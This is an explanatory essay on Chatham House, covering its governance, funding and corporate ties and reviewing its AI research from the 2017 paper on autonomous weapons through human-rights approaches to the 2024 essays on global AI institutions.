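# Chatham House and its work on international AI governance

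## How Chatham House works and who pays for its AI research

Chatham House, formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs, is a policy institute in London that studies international affairs. Its everyday name comes from its building on St James's Square, where William Pitt, the first Earl of Chatham, once lived. The founders set it up in 1920, after the First World War, to help states understand one another and "to uphold the rule of law over the rule of force", in the words of Chatham House's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2025). It is a charity and had an average of 182 employees in the year to March 2025, about half of them in research. Its researchers have published on artificial intelligence since 2017, at first mostly on weapons and more recently on how governments might manage the most capable models.

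In 1926, George V granted the institute a royal charter, a document from the Crown that creates a corporation and fixes its powers. In an article for the website On Think Tanks, Chatham House explained that the charter obliges it to maintain "rigorous impartiality and objectivity" in its research. The members elect most of a Council of trustees, which appoints a director with full executive authority over the staff.

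That director is Bronwen Maddox, a former journalist who previously ran the Institute for Government, a think tank on how Britain is governed. She succeeded Robin Niblett in August 2022, after Chatham House (2022) announced her appointment that spring. Niblett had led the institute since 2007, so the AI work began under him. Maddox still held the post in September 2026, when she signed the director's statement in Chatham House's *Annual review 2025/26* (2026). The institute also has three presidents, who do not run it. They are currently Helen Clark, Theresa May and Valerie Amos, according to a news release from Chatham House (2025).

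### The Chatham House Rule

Many people know the institute only for the Chatham House Rule, which dates from 1927 and is one sentence long. In Chatham House's wording, participants in a meeting held under the Rule "are free to use the information received", but they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant. Any group can adopt the Rule.

Suppose an employee of an AI company tells a meeting under the Rule that her firm gave outside testers five days with its newest model before release. A journalist in the room may write that outside testers sometimes get as little as five days. He may not name her or her company, or mention that a certain minister attended, even if the minister never spoke. He must also leave out details that would identify her, such as "a company that released a model this month" if only one company did. If the meeting had been on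 the record, he could have quoted her by name. If it had been off the record, he could not have published the information. Under Chatham House's *Code of conduct*, members who break the Rule can lose their membership.

The institute itself uses the Rule for only a small proportion of its meetings, and many of its AI events are on the record. In October 2025, Alex Krasodomski, who directs its technology programme, opened an event with safety and research staff from the AI companies Cohere and Anthropic by telling the audience that they were, "contrary to being at Chatham House, on the record today". Chatham House (2025) published the transcript. Denmark's technology ambassador, Casper Klynge, mistakenly thought the Rule applied to a public panel on technology and diplomacy, apparently held in December 2019. "I thought it was Chatham House Rules, but apparently, this is public", he said, before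 comparing dealing with big technology companies to dealing with the Taliban and adding that he was joking. Chatham House's transcript includes these remarks.

Some of Chatham House's work closest to policy happens in private. In 2024/25 its technology programme held a closed roundtable on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a guide for companies that need to comply with the EU's AI Act. Chatham House reported that more than 40 people involved in developing the code took part, and the meeting produced public recommendations. Readers can criticise these recommendations but cannot tell from them who argued for each one, which matters more when some of the people who attend such meetings work for the companies under discussion.

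### Whose views the papers carry

Chatham House writes in *Our mission and values*, "We do not take institutional positions on policy," and adds that its experts' views are not formal positions of the institute. A headline such as "Chatham House calls for a global AI agency" is therefore nearly always wrong. Named individuals made that call in a paper the institute published, and their colleagues are free to publish the opposite case.

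Chatham House puts its policy reports through external peer review, in which outside specialists read and criticise a draft. This gives readers some reason to expect that the facts are sound and that the authors have answered the obvious objections. It does not establish that a report's proposals are right. Most of the AI papers argue for what governments should do, and a reviewer can think such an argument well made while disagreeing with it entirely. *Principles of independent research, convening and fundraising* (2013, last revised in October 2024) commits the institute to peer review only for policy reports, and not for the short opinion articles that make up much of its output.

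Chatham House's work on public AI is somewhat at odds with its no-position policy. The institute belongs to the Public AI Network, a coalition that promotes public AI, meaning models, computing power or data provided by or for the public instead of for private profit. In its latest review, the institute claims a "pivotal role" in launching such systems and credits itself with working with the coalition to influence more than $900 million in funding commitments. By joining the coalition and counting this money among its achievements, it has in some practical sense taken a side, even if the work can be described as experts pursuing their own conclusions with the institute's help. Readers should probably treat Chatham House as neutral between governments and parties, but somewhat less neutral on whether public AI is a good idea.

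### From cyber policy to an AI programme

Chatham House came to AI through its older work on security and the internet. The International Security Programme, whose staff covered cybersecurity, was one of two teams that handled AI early on, according to Digital Watch's *Chatham House*, a profile in a directory of organisations active in technology policy. Chatham House had also started an academic journal on cyber policy in 2016, a year before its first AI paper. The two fields raise similar questions because in both, private companies build the technology, the same tools have civilian and military uses, and rules made in one country affect others.

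The second team was the Digital Society Initiative. At the panel with Klynge, Niblett said the institute had set it up about a year and a half earlier, so around the middle of 2018, the year the institute also published its first long report on AI. He said it was needed because technology had become "so interwoven with all aspects of policy" that it required a team working across all the others. Marjorie Buchser ran the initiative. According to her Chatham House profile, she had led digital innovation projects at the World Economic Forum and then worked on campaigns about digital inclusion, climate and migration. Her OECD profile gives her title as Head of Innovation Partnerships and Digital Society Initiative, so she was also responsible for partnerships.

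The initiative is now the Digital Society Programme, and Buchser is a consulting fellow there. Its director, Krasodomski, was research director at Demos, another London think tank, until 2022 and co-founded an AI start-up, CASM Technology, according to Chatham House's profile of Alex Krasodomski. Isabella Wilkinson, a research fellow who works on the geopolitics of AI governance, started in the International Security Programme, as did the institute's work on AI, according to Chatham House's profile of Isabella Wilkinson. The institute has grouped its thematic research programmes into two centres. Marc Weller became head of the centre for global governance and security in February 2026, and in the announcement by Chatham House (2026) he named AI governance among the problems he wanted it to answer.

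Chatham House's *Digital Society Programme* page describes the private sector as a new centre of digital power and says the team's job is to get "old and emergent centres of technology power" to talk to each other. This is a reasonable aim for a convening institute, but it means the programme needs technology companies to take part, regardless of its views on them.

The results appear in a number of places:

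- Research papers are the long reports that make a full argument, and most of the work that matters for AI governance is in them.
- Expert comments are short articles on current events, of which the institute published 249 in 2024/25, against 33 publications of the longer kind.
- *International Affairs*, founded in 1922, is an academic journal that ranked third of 173 in its field in 2025 by impact factor, a measure of how often other scholars cite its recent articles.
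- The *Journal of Cyber Policy* is the academic journal from 2016, and covers the internet, security and digital technology.
- *The World Today* is a quarterly magazine for general readers, and The World Today's *Autumn 2026* (2026) issue asked six experts for their hopes and fears about AI.
- Podcasts include *Independent Thinking*, which Maddox hosts.
- Events, public and private, came to more than 300 in 2025/26.
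- Common Futures Conversations is a platform that connects more than 1,500 young people around the world to discuss international affairs.

### Who pays

The institute's income was £20.18 million in the year to 31 March 2025, the most recent year in the Charity Commission's *Financial history* of the charity. It had been £24.44 million four years earlier. The audited accounts break the latest figure down as follows.

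| Source of income, year to March 2025 | £ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research (mainly grants) | 13.08 | 65% |
| Membership subscriptions | 3.23 | 16% |
| Trading subsidiary | 1.29 | 6% |
| Donations | 1.17 | 6% |
| Dissemination | 0.70 | 3% |
| Investments | 0.57 | 3% |
| Events and other | 0.14 | 1% |

These figures have no separate line for companies, so the share of income that comes from them cannot be worked out. Companies can contribute through research sponsorship, membership fees or conferences. The closest available estimate comes from the accounts, which state that central fundraising brings in about a third of income and that its largest parts are corporate and philanthropic. Companies therefore supply less than a third of income by that route, plus whatever they give directly to research projects. Chatham House's *Annual review 2023/24* (2024) had pages on funding, financial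 headlines, and funders and members, but the 2025/26 review has no funding figures.

Technology companies are not among the four top institutional funders that Chatham House names for 2024/25. Those are the Open Society Foundations, the British foreign ministry, Canada's foreign ministry and the Children's Investment Fund Foundation. (The institute says that it receives no subsidy from the British government. Both things are true, because governments pay for particular projects and give no general grant.)

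Chatham House's *Corporate members* (2026) list, updated in July 2026, includes several technology companies. Apple is a partner, which is the top tier. Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and TikTok are major corporate members, and Cisco is a standard one. Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are all absent, even though their staff often speak at the institute. Despite its title, the list also includes the Ministry of Defence, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the British department responsible for AI policy.

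The membership fee mostly buys access. Chatham House's brochure *Major Corporate Membership*, held in the British government's contracts database, offers director's briefings, "C-suite dinners" and private breakfasts with senior speakers and the institute's experts. The institute's fundraisers now concentrate on partnerships worth £100,000 or more that combine several such products, and the accounts give Apple as an example of a partner that buys more than one.

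### The Google project

The *Responsible AI and Society* project is the best test of whether any of this affects the research. According to the project's page, people outside industry are often poorly placed to judge whether an AI developer acts on its stated principles. The project is meant to change that through a series of events and consultations. Chatham House runs it "in cooperation with Google", which funds it together with the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation.

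Google, an AI developer with stated principles, is helping to host and pay for a discussion of how outsiders should judge such companies.

Nothing in the public record supports the crude version of the objection, that Google bought the conclusions. Chatham House promises to keep control of its research and events whoever funds them, and to refuse money that would constrain it. It aims to find more than one funder for any project that leads to policy recommendations, and this project had two, both named on the page. There is also a decent argument for including Google, since a discussion of what developers do in practice would be limited without any developers.

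A more serious worry is that funders can influence which questions get researched. About 91 per cent of the institute's research income in 2024/25 was restricted, meaning it was given for a specific purpose. Researchers can have complete control over a funded project and still be unable to run another that nobody will fund. A company can benefit from this without changing any of the research, by paying for a debate on "what is responsible AI in practice" and not for one on, say, whether to break up large AI companies. Promises of editorial control do not solve that problem. Diverse funding does help, and the institute has long had many funders. In an older piece for the transparency campaign Transparify, *The road to transparency is not entirely straightforward*, it counted over 500 sources for an income of nearly £17 million. But that figure covers the whole institute, and a single programme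 can still depend on a few funders.

The other safeguards apply only partly to this project. Peer review covers policy reports, but the project's page describes mainly events and consultation. Staff must attend to conflicts of interest and refer serious cases to the Council, and each year the director and Council see a list of every named donation above £10,000. Outsiders see less, since the project page does not give the size of Google's contribution or explain what "cooperation" involved, such as whether Google suggested speakers or commented on the agenda. The rule on confidential commissioned work has also become vaguer. An earlier version of the principles, from Chatham House (2020), capped such work at five per cent of annual income, while the current version allows it "exceptionally" and sets no numerical limit.

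Chatham House refuses tobacco money altogether. It accepts oil and gas companies as members but takes no money from them for conferences, public events or its Environment and Society Centre. Its donor policy sets no equivalent limit for technology companies. If the oil and gas rule applied to them, Google could join the institute but could not sponsor a public event or fund the Digital Society Programme.

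Maddox raised the broader issue in her foreword to a 2024 essay collection on AI from Chatham House, where she asked how far the power of big technology companies over policymaking now extends. The accounts for the following year record continuing discussions in the Council about the independence and balance of the institute's research and the risk to its reputation, but not what prompted them. The exposure also varies from paper to paper. For example, the institute's 2026 work on AI crises was supported by the Ford Foundation, which does not sell AI models.

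## From warfare to human rights, 2017 to early 2023

Chatham House's first AI paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (2017), was about weapons. In January 2017 campaigners were calling for a ban on "killer robots". Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who ran a robotics laboratory at Duke University, wrote the paper because she thought the debate needed a better account of what such machines could do.

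Cummings distinguishes automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system follows if-then rules and always gives the same output for the same input. An autonomous system estimates the best action from sensor data, so the same input can lead to different behaviour. By this definition, most military drones of the time were automated, including those that took off, photographed a target and flew home without help.

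She then sorts the reasoning a pilot or a weapon needs into four kinds. The first three come from a scheme the engineer Jens Rasmussen published in 1983, and Cummings added the fourth.

| Kind of reasoning | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Fast, practised reactions | Adjusting the controls to match the dials |
| Rule | Following a stored procedure | Turning to the manual when a fire light comes on |
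| Knowledge | Building a mental model when no procedure fits | Ditching US Airways Flight 1549 in the Hudson River in 2009 |
| Expertise | Quick judgement and intuition under the greatest uncertainty | Deciding whether to release a weapon |

Computers were good at the first kind and poor at the last, which Cummings attributed to uncertainty. An autopilot repeatedly measures and corrects the gap between where the aircraft is and where it should be. Equations can handle that as long as the sensors work. Procedures are also fairly easy to program, but somebody has to write them beforehand, and when two systems fail at once it may be unclear which procedure applies. A human pilot can then imagine how each option would turn out. Cummings argued that the algorithms of 2017 could consider only the variables their designers had identified, and were not guaranteed to recognise an event even slightly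 different from their training data.

The same task can therefore be easy to automate in one place and hard in another. Navigation is mostly a matter of rules, but it is easier for a drone, which has good sensors and flies through nearly empty air, than for a driverless car, which has to predict what every nearby cyclist will do in the next few seconds. A missile could already hit a fixed target on a military base, but Cummings did not think a drone could confirm from live video that it had found a particular person and that its weapon would kill nobody else.

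Some of her evidence was already old. She cites image-recognition systems that named objects correctly 15.8 per cent of the time when choosing among 22,000 categories, and 60 to 70 per cent of the time when choosing among 1,000. Those figures come from papers of 2012 and 2014, and the best systems were clearly better by 2017. She also wavers on whether the weakness is permanent. She calls such algorithms "inherently brittle", but a little later says that true expertise is beyond computers "for now", which is much easier to defend.

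Her other argument was that companies were developing autonomous vehicles faster than the military because they spent more on research and attracted more engineers. Driverless cars began as a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, which ran from 2004 to 2007. Ten years later, companies were close to selling them, while military vehicles had made little progress. Aerospace and defence firms spent about 15 per cent as much on research as information and communication firms did, and a third as much as carmakers. Engineers moved to the companies with more money, and in 2015 Uber hired 40 roboticists from a single centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The armed forces also slowed their own progress. The US Air Force preferred aircraft with pilots, even though an F-22 cost $68,362 an hour to fly and a Predator drone cost $3,679.

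Cummings concluded that a ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to write, because the software that guides a missile may closely resemble the software that guides a delivery drone. She also concluded that defence companies short of good engineers might field weapons without testing them properly. Ivers (2017) highlighted this danger in *Who will have the AI edge?*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Cummings also asked whether armed forces would end up leasing critical AI services from Google, Amazon or Facebook.

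The spending figures are a rough guide, since they cover whole industries and most of that research had nothing to do with autonomy. Still, she was right about the direction. The 2017 text includes the claim that Google "has long distanced itself from military contracts". That sentence is missing from Chatham House's June 2018 reprint, perhaps because the press had by then reported Google's work on drone footage for the Pentagon. Katja Bego's 2026 paper on defence technology also covers the relationship between armed forces and technology companies.

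### Disruption Anticipated

The reprint was one chapter of *Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs: Disruption Anticipated* (2018), the institute's first long report on AI, by Cummings, Roff and colleagues. The report looks 10 to 15 years ahead, to 2028–2033. In the introduction, Jacob Parakilas and Hannah Bryce divide the possible uses of AI in international politics into three roles.

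- **Analytical:** AI could watch the sensors that check whether states are keeping to an arms control treaty, a job that bores human specialists. Parakilas and Bryce expected such uses to change how officials see the world, though only gradually.
- **Predictive:** AI could forecast the positions and tactics of the other side in a negotiation. If such forecasts became accurate and trusted, states that had them would gain power over states that did not.
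- **Operational:** AI could drive lorries or fly strike aircraft. Parakilas and Bryce thought this the furthest off, and doubted that an aircraft without a pilot would by itself change the balance of power.

They noted that algorithms did not yet necessarily predict more accurately than people. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to both people and AI, as AFP (October 2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The power gap they described now looks like a practical issue for foreign ministries.

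They were even more doubtful about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task that currently requires human intelligence. They thought it would probably take "decades, or perhaps centuries", and the executive summary describes AI in 2018, and very likely for the foreseeable future, as "somewhat mundane".

That was much too confident. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of exactly how the work of multiplying two very large grids of numbers grows with their size, a problem mathematicians had been working on for decades. Andreas Maier (November 2026) described the result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. AI still cannot do everything a person can, and some of its failures are the kind Cummings described. In the same month California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a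 construction closure and one tried to get around the highway patrol cars holding back traffic. But according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026), Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week and are involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

The mistake affected the report's advice, because Parakilas and Bryce argued that AGI was so distant that analysts could reasonably concentrate on nearer and narrower uses of AI. The period the report was meant to cover ends in about a year and a half at the earliest, and governments are already arguing about very capable general systems.

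Heather Roff's chapter is about human security, an idea the UN promoted from 1994 that puts the safety of people before that of states. She thought AI could help aid agencies and governments foresee crises, plan a response and give people on the ground the means to act. One of her examples was EMBERS, a system that combined tweets, news, satellite images and restaurant bookings to forecast major social events up to eight days ahead, with a reported accuracy of 94 per cent. Another was planning software for UN peacekeeping, where a new mission takes six to twelve months to deploy.

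This second example is less convincing, because Roff herself attributes the delay largely to the UN's procedures, internal politics and flat budget, which better logistics software would not change. She is more persuasive on the dangers. Aid agencies were asking refugees for fingerprints to prevent fraud, and a hostile government could use the same records to find them. She wanted humanitarian AI to be open source, with strong protection for the data behind it.

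Kenneth Cukier, writing on economics, expected a boom in productivity. The forecasts he collected ranged from under $3 trillion over ten years, in a study funded by Facebook, to as much as $33 trillion a year, from Bank of America Merrill Lynch. With estimates that far apart, we can conclude little except that the forecasters expected something big. His best point is that GDP and measured productivity can fall when people are no worse off, as when someone uses a free translation service instead of paying a translator. He also warned that AI would create wealth without spreading it more equally. The boom has been slow to arrive. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large", though if Cukier is right, the statistics would miss some of those gains.

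Cummings and colleagues end with six recommendations:

- Governments should train and keep their own AI experts, so that they do not depend on the United States and China.
- Governments, companies and foundations should pay for humanitarian AI, which the market will not supply.
- People outside the field should learn what AI can and cannot do.
- Armed forces and commercial developers should work closely together, especially on safety.
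- Policymakers and technologists should write clear codes of practice.
- Developers and regulators should pay particular attention to how people and machines hand tasks to each other.

The first is an early version of what people now call sovereign AI. The last came partly from a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla in self-drive mode failed to tell a white lorry from the sky and its driver did not step in.

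### Nuclear command, the laws of war and personalized news

Two other researchers at the institute, Beyza Unal and Patricia Lewis, studied a narrower danger in their January 2018 paper, *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*. They pointed out that engineers designed many of these systems in the early days of computing and gave little thought to hackers. Without seizing control of a missile, an attacker could feed false data into an early-warning system and persuade a government that it was under attack. Leaders who suspect tampering may also not trust a true warning. The paper is more about cyberattacks than AI, but the same worry applies to any software that gives information to people who have only a few minutes to decide.

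Yasmin Afina worked on how international law applies to military AI. In August 2020 an algorithm beat a US Air Force pilot 5–0 in DARPA's simulated dogfights. Later that month Afina published a comment, *Rage Against the Algorithm*, on the risks of overestimating military AI. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants. The dogfights did not test this because they involved no civilians, and a system trained on unrepresentative data may get it wrong even if it flies well.

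The 2018 report had left out elections because, Parakilas and Bryce explained, public concern about AI and disinformation grew only as they were finishing it. They promised further work. Sophia Ignatidou's 2019 paper, *AI-driven Personalization in Digital Media*, covered part of the subject by examining software that chooses what each person reads or watches. Disinformation campaigns had already exploited such software with ease on social media, and she warned that newspapers and broadcasters were adopting similar methods with almost no oversight. When each voter sees different material, outsiders have trouble checking what anyone was told. Ignatidou wanted publishers to rewrite their editorial codes for these systems, but did not think codes would be enough, so she also wanted media regulators to be able to study the systems and punish manipulation.

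### Kate Jones and the case for human rights law

Her doubt about voluntary codes became the main theme of *AI governance and human rights* (Jones, 2023), published in January 2023. Kate Jones, then an associate fellow in the institute's International Law Programme, argued that governments and companies were struggling to invent principles for AI when international law already contained a good set.

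By then one inventory listed more than 165 sets of AI ethics guidelines. Most favoured fairness and transparency but defined them differently. Jones quotes Philip Alston, a former UN expert on extreme poverty: "as long as you are focused on ethics, it's mine against yours". A company can choose the version that suits it, and no court will enforce it. In a review of 36 prominent sets of principles, 23 mentioned human rights, but only five used human rights as a framework. Jones restated the practical problem a month later in Carnegie Council's *Human Rights Should be at the Heart of AI and Technology Governance* (2023): companies could not work out what to do, governments did not know how to regulate, and individuals did not know what standards to expect.

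Human rights law has several advantages over this. Every state has joined at least some of the main treaties, and courts have spent 70 years working out what the words mean. The law also has a method for cases where values conflict. If a government restricts a protest, for example, the UN Human Rights Committee asks in turn whether the restriction interferes with the right of peaceful assembly, whether it has a basis in law, and whether it is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim such as public safety. Some rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no balancing. Jones also argues that governments were too divided to agree on anything new, so it made sense to use what they had already accepted.

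She calls human rights law a baseline to which governments and companies can add further rules, and does not think it is sufficient by itself. She divides its contribution into principles, processes and remedies.

**Principles** are the standards that an AI system should meet. Privacy and non-discrimination are the familiar ones. In one case, software that US hospitals used to allocate extra care measured illness by each patient's predicted future costs. Because hospitals had spent less on black patients, the software referred them to specialist programmes less often. Discrimination law already covers indirect cases like this, where a rule that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group. Jones also applies rights that few people had considered in this context. A billboard that reads the faces of passers-by and adjusts its advertisement may store no personal data, so privacy law can miss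 it, but the right to freedom of thought might cover it. She admits that nobody yet knows exactly where the line between persuasion and manipulation falls under that right.

**Processes** are the steps that developers and governments take to meet those standards. Many companies already assessed the impact of their AI systems, and Jones compares these assessments with human rights due diligence, the procedure that the UN recommends to businesses. The company assessments were often secret, covered only a few issues such as bias, and stopped once the product was on sale. Some also weighed the risk of harm against the expected benefits, whereas due diligence requires a company to reduce the risk. Governments needed checks too. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine of the Dutch government's algorithms, and six failed.

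**Remedies** are what people can get when something goes wrong, and many sets of ethics principles offered none. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to stop using SyRI, a program that predicted which benefit claimants might commit fraud. The government would not explain how SyRI worked, and used it only in poor neighbourhoods. The court found that the law behind it violated the right to private life. Jones argues that groups should be able to challenge a whole system, because AI can do a small wrong to very many people and individual complaints will not be enough.

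Another of Jones's cases, on the use of facial recognition by South Wales Police, shows how much the method can leave open. The force scanned faces at public events and compared them with a watch list. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal found that this had no proper legal basis, and that the force had not taken reasonable steps to check the software for racial or gender bias. But the court declined to say that the police had struck the wrong balance between individuals and the community, and the force later brought the technology back for some uses. Jones takes this as evidence that human rights law is flexible and does not simply ban things. It is less reassuring for developers who want to know in advance whether a product is lawful, because they can learn from the law which questions to ask but may have to wait for a judge to answer them.

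The main objection to her argument is that human rights treaties bind states, while companies build most AI. Jones replies that the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011, cover both. States must protect people from abuses by companies, and companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate. Investors and national laws were also pushing companies to do this, and she thought a proposed EU directive to make due diligence compulsory for large firms would be "transformative".

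This answers the claim that human rights have nothing to do with companies, but it does not show that human rights law binds companies as it binds states. The Guiding Principles are not a treaty, and a company that ignores its "responsibility" breaks no law unless a government has passed one. Jones more or less accepts this when she writes that a purely voluntary approach is unlikely to protect people adequately. Her case therefore depends on governments passing laws, which the ethics principles also needed.

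Governments have since done so only in part. The EU adopted the directive in 2024, then narrowed and delayed it. In September 2024, the Council of Europe opened for signature the AI treaty that Jones had hoped would clarify the law. The treaty applies directly to public authorities but lets each country choose how to deal with private companies, so the gap between states and companies remains, even though this was the treaty most likely to close it.

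The paper also appeared weeks after ChatGPT, and nearly all its examples are systems built for one purpose, such as scoring benefit claimants. Jones says an AI system's effect on human rights depends heavily on where people use it. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee most of its uses, which makes due diligence harder for the companies that now matter most.

### Questioning the assumptions

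Three months later the Digital Society Initiative published *Recalibrating assumptions on AI* (Holland Michel, 2023), a paper on the beliefs behind AI policy. Holland Michel read national AI strategies, bills and technical papers, and found the same four ideas repeated with little evidence: that AI is intelligent, that more data makes better AI, that states are in a race to develop it, and that engineers can build ethics into it. He thinks some assumptions are useful, such as policymakers' usual assumption that any AI system may be biased. But he argues that governments had stopped testing these four, and that the ideas suited a small group of powerful interests.

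His view of ethics is close to Jones's. He argues that making AI ethical may require uncomfortable changes in the organisations that use it, and that a technical fix cannot bring about those changes. He also points out that collecting data carries risks that sometimes outweigh the benefit to AI.

His attack on the first assumption has held up less well. He wrote that AI was "inherently limited" in its capacity to replicate human intelligence, and cited the failure to deploy driverless cars at scale. He also criticised governments for planning around AGI, including Britain's, which had promised in its strategy to "take seriously the possibility of AGI". In late 2026 the British position looks wiser. He made a stronger point when he warned that success at games or in writing essays does not prove that a system is safe in a hospital or on a road.

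Holland Michel argues that racing to develop and deploy AI faster than rivals, for fear of losing power to them, could prevent a state from adopting AI in a way that serves the common good. A government in a hurry has less time to ask whether an application works or whether its agencies are ready to use it. He recommends assessing a system's risks before anyone builds it, and says the people most likely to suffer from those risks should have a say in whether to accept them.

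A government that believes there is a race could accept all of this and still race. It might agree that everyone would be better off going slower, but fear that slowing down alone would give a rival the lead. Holland Michel's advice is for individual governments, which would find it difficult to deal with this fear on their own.

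## From new global institutions to sovereign AI, 2023 to spring 2026

In November 2023 Britain brought governments and AI companies to Bletchley Park for the AI Safety Summit, the first international summit on the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Olivia O'Sullivan (2023), who directs the institute's programme on Britain's place in the world, urged Britain in *AI Safety Summit* to use the event to take on "a problem-solving role" in governing AI. A week before the summit she chaired a Chatham House panel, where she described the United States as the leader in innovation, China as an industrial power and the EU as the largest regulator, roles that Britain, like most countries, did not hold.

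The panel disagreed about whether the summit should concentrate on frontier risks. Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists, thought those risks were serious and near. He listed cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, called the focus "a bit too narrow", because algorithms already in everyday use were harming people and regulators lacked the capacity to deal with them. Bengio wanted governments to register the largest models and license their developers, and to start at once without waiting for a treaty. Bennett said she would probably want much the same outcomes.

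Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, said it would be "mad to leave China out" and worried that the summit would be a cosy meeting of American companies. China attended and signed the summit's declaration.

Elliot Jones, one of the institute's authors, credited Bletchley and the Seoul summit of May 2024 with the creation of AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada. These government bodies test advanced models and study their risks, but Jones noted that no single global institution coordinated such work. By the Paris summit of February 2025, the focus had shifted to sovereignty. Chatham House's later paper on sovereign AI opens with President Macron's remarks there about "sovereignty and strategic self-determination", and his comment that "there is no such thing as happy vassalage".

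### Nine essays and three proposals

Elliot Jones's essay appeared in *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024), a collection of nine essays that the institute published in June 2024 with financial support from Google. The collection includes several ideas for new institutions, three of them described in some detail.

Elliot Jones (a different person from Kate Jones, who wrote the human rights paper) examined a "CERN for AI", an idea already popular with some academics and policymakers. CERN is the physics laboratory near Geneva that more than 20 states fund jointly because none could afford its particle accelerators alone. An AI version would work roughly like this:

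1. Governments pay into a common budget and run the organisation through a council. At CERN each member state has one vote.
2. The money buys data centres, which researchers from countries without much computing power can also use.
3. The organisation negotiates access to the best models of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with their training data and details of their design.
4. Its researchers compare the safety and bias of different companies' models, and publish benchmarks and auditing tools that companies have little commercial reason to provide.

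The organisation would probably not build frontier models itself, and most of the difficulties follow from that. It would depend on companies for information they would rather keep secret. Good researchers might prefer to work where the best models are, and those who left a company to join would no longer see what was happening inside it. Testing might require copies of the models, which could leak. A central laboratory would also miss harms that appear only when a system is in use. Elliot Jones worried less about construction, since a data centre can grow a few racks of chips at a time, while CERN's largest accelerator took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers a decade to build.

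I think the dependence on companies is the most serious of these problems, because CERN's physicists own their accelerator and do not have to borrow it from a business with a commercial interest. In the introduction, Alex Krasodomski listed a CERN-like body among the institutions that AI governance "will need", but Elliot Jones was undecided and warned that it might prove "too expensive, too cumbersome, or simply unnecessary".

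Brandon Jackson proposed a publicly owned British AI Corporation, modelled on the BBC. He started from a 2023 poll in which only 18 per cent of British people trusted technology companies to develop AI responsibly, and 14 per cent trusted the government to regulate it responsibly. He thought people would not use AI enough to raise productivity until they trusted whoever built it.

The corporation's charter would commit it to "fairness, honesty and creativity", and the public could hold it to those commitments. It would start with about £250 million and preferential access to public supercomputers, and would then be funded mainly by income from people using its products. This funding model follows the early BBC, which took a share of the price of every radio set sold and so had to make programmes people wanted. The corporation would pay museums and libraries for data instead of scraping it,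 compete for government contracts, and switch off functions that turned out to make workplaces less fair.

The budget looks small. By Jackson's own arithmetic, £250 million would pay 500 people £100,000 a year for five years, leaving nothing for other expenses. The BBC comparison is also less helpful than it seems, because in 1922 the BBC was a private company owned by radio manufacturers and had no domestic competitors. An AI corporation would compete with popular free products, and if its income depended on usage, it would have an incentive to chase attention as their makers do. Public AI has advanced more through models than through corporations. One example is Switzerland's Apertus, a fully open, multilingual public model.

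Thomas Schneider wrote about an institution that already existed or nearly did, the Council of Europe's AI treaty. He chaired the committee that negotiated it, so he was not a neutral judge. He compared AI to engines. No country has a single "engine law", but all have rules for cars, aircraft, drivers and fuel, and these differ from place to place. The treaty therefore requires each country to apply its existing commitments on human rights, democracy and the rule of law to AI, and creates no new human rights. Each country can do this through its own legal system but must report regularly on what it has done. More detailed rules can follow in small, frequent "releases", like software updates.

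This flexibility was meant to help more countries join. Ten countries from outside Europe, including the United States and Japan, took part in the negotiations, and Schneider writes that one of the hardest tasks was to lower European expectations about how those countries would regulate private companies. That helps explain the treaty's gap on private companies, which weakened Kate Jones's argument. Schneider thought a stricter text would have attracted fewer countries. He may be right, but even with more members, a treaty that requires little of them on private companies has limited value, because companies build most AI.

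The other essays are more about who holds power over AI:

- **Open models:** Alek Tarkowski argued that keeping models secret in the name of safety adds a danger of its own, control by a few companies, and that open models reduce it. The usual objection is that anyone can misuse an open model and nobody can recall it. He replied that most fears about AI were exaggerated, which was easier to argue about the models of 2024 than about those of 2026.
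- **African languages:** Kathleen Siminyu cited a 2023 test in which ChatGPT scored about zero at translation involving Zulu, while models built by native speakers did much better. Arthur Gwagwa warned of "digital colonialism" and wanted African ideas about community to help shape global rules.
- **Company power:** In her foreword, Bronwen Maddox recalled that Ukraine's army had come to depend on Elon Musk's Starlink satellites, which left it unclear who decided on their use. She added that states still shape what companies can do, as the United States does with its controls on chip exports.

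### The case for using what already exists

A month earlier, the institute's journal, *International Affairs*, had published an argument against ambitious new bodies. In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the UN, UNESCO, the OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe were already working on AI. They called the result a weak "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with nobody in overall charge and few links between them. They wanted governments to strengthen those links and give the existing bodies more capacity.

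Their reasons concern distrust between states and the weaknesses of existing international institutions. With no world government to enforce promises, states have to guess whether others will keep theirs, and they are especially suspicious about AI because it brings military and economic advantage. At a UN Security Council meeting in 2023, for instance, a Chinese delegate complained that American export controls were undermining cooperation. International institutions could ease this suspicion, but they have more members than they used to, change slowly and duplicate each other's work. A new agency would face the same suspicion and might add to the duplication.

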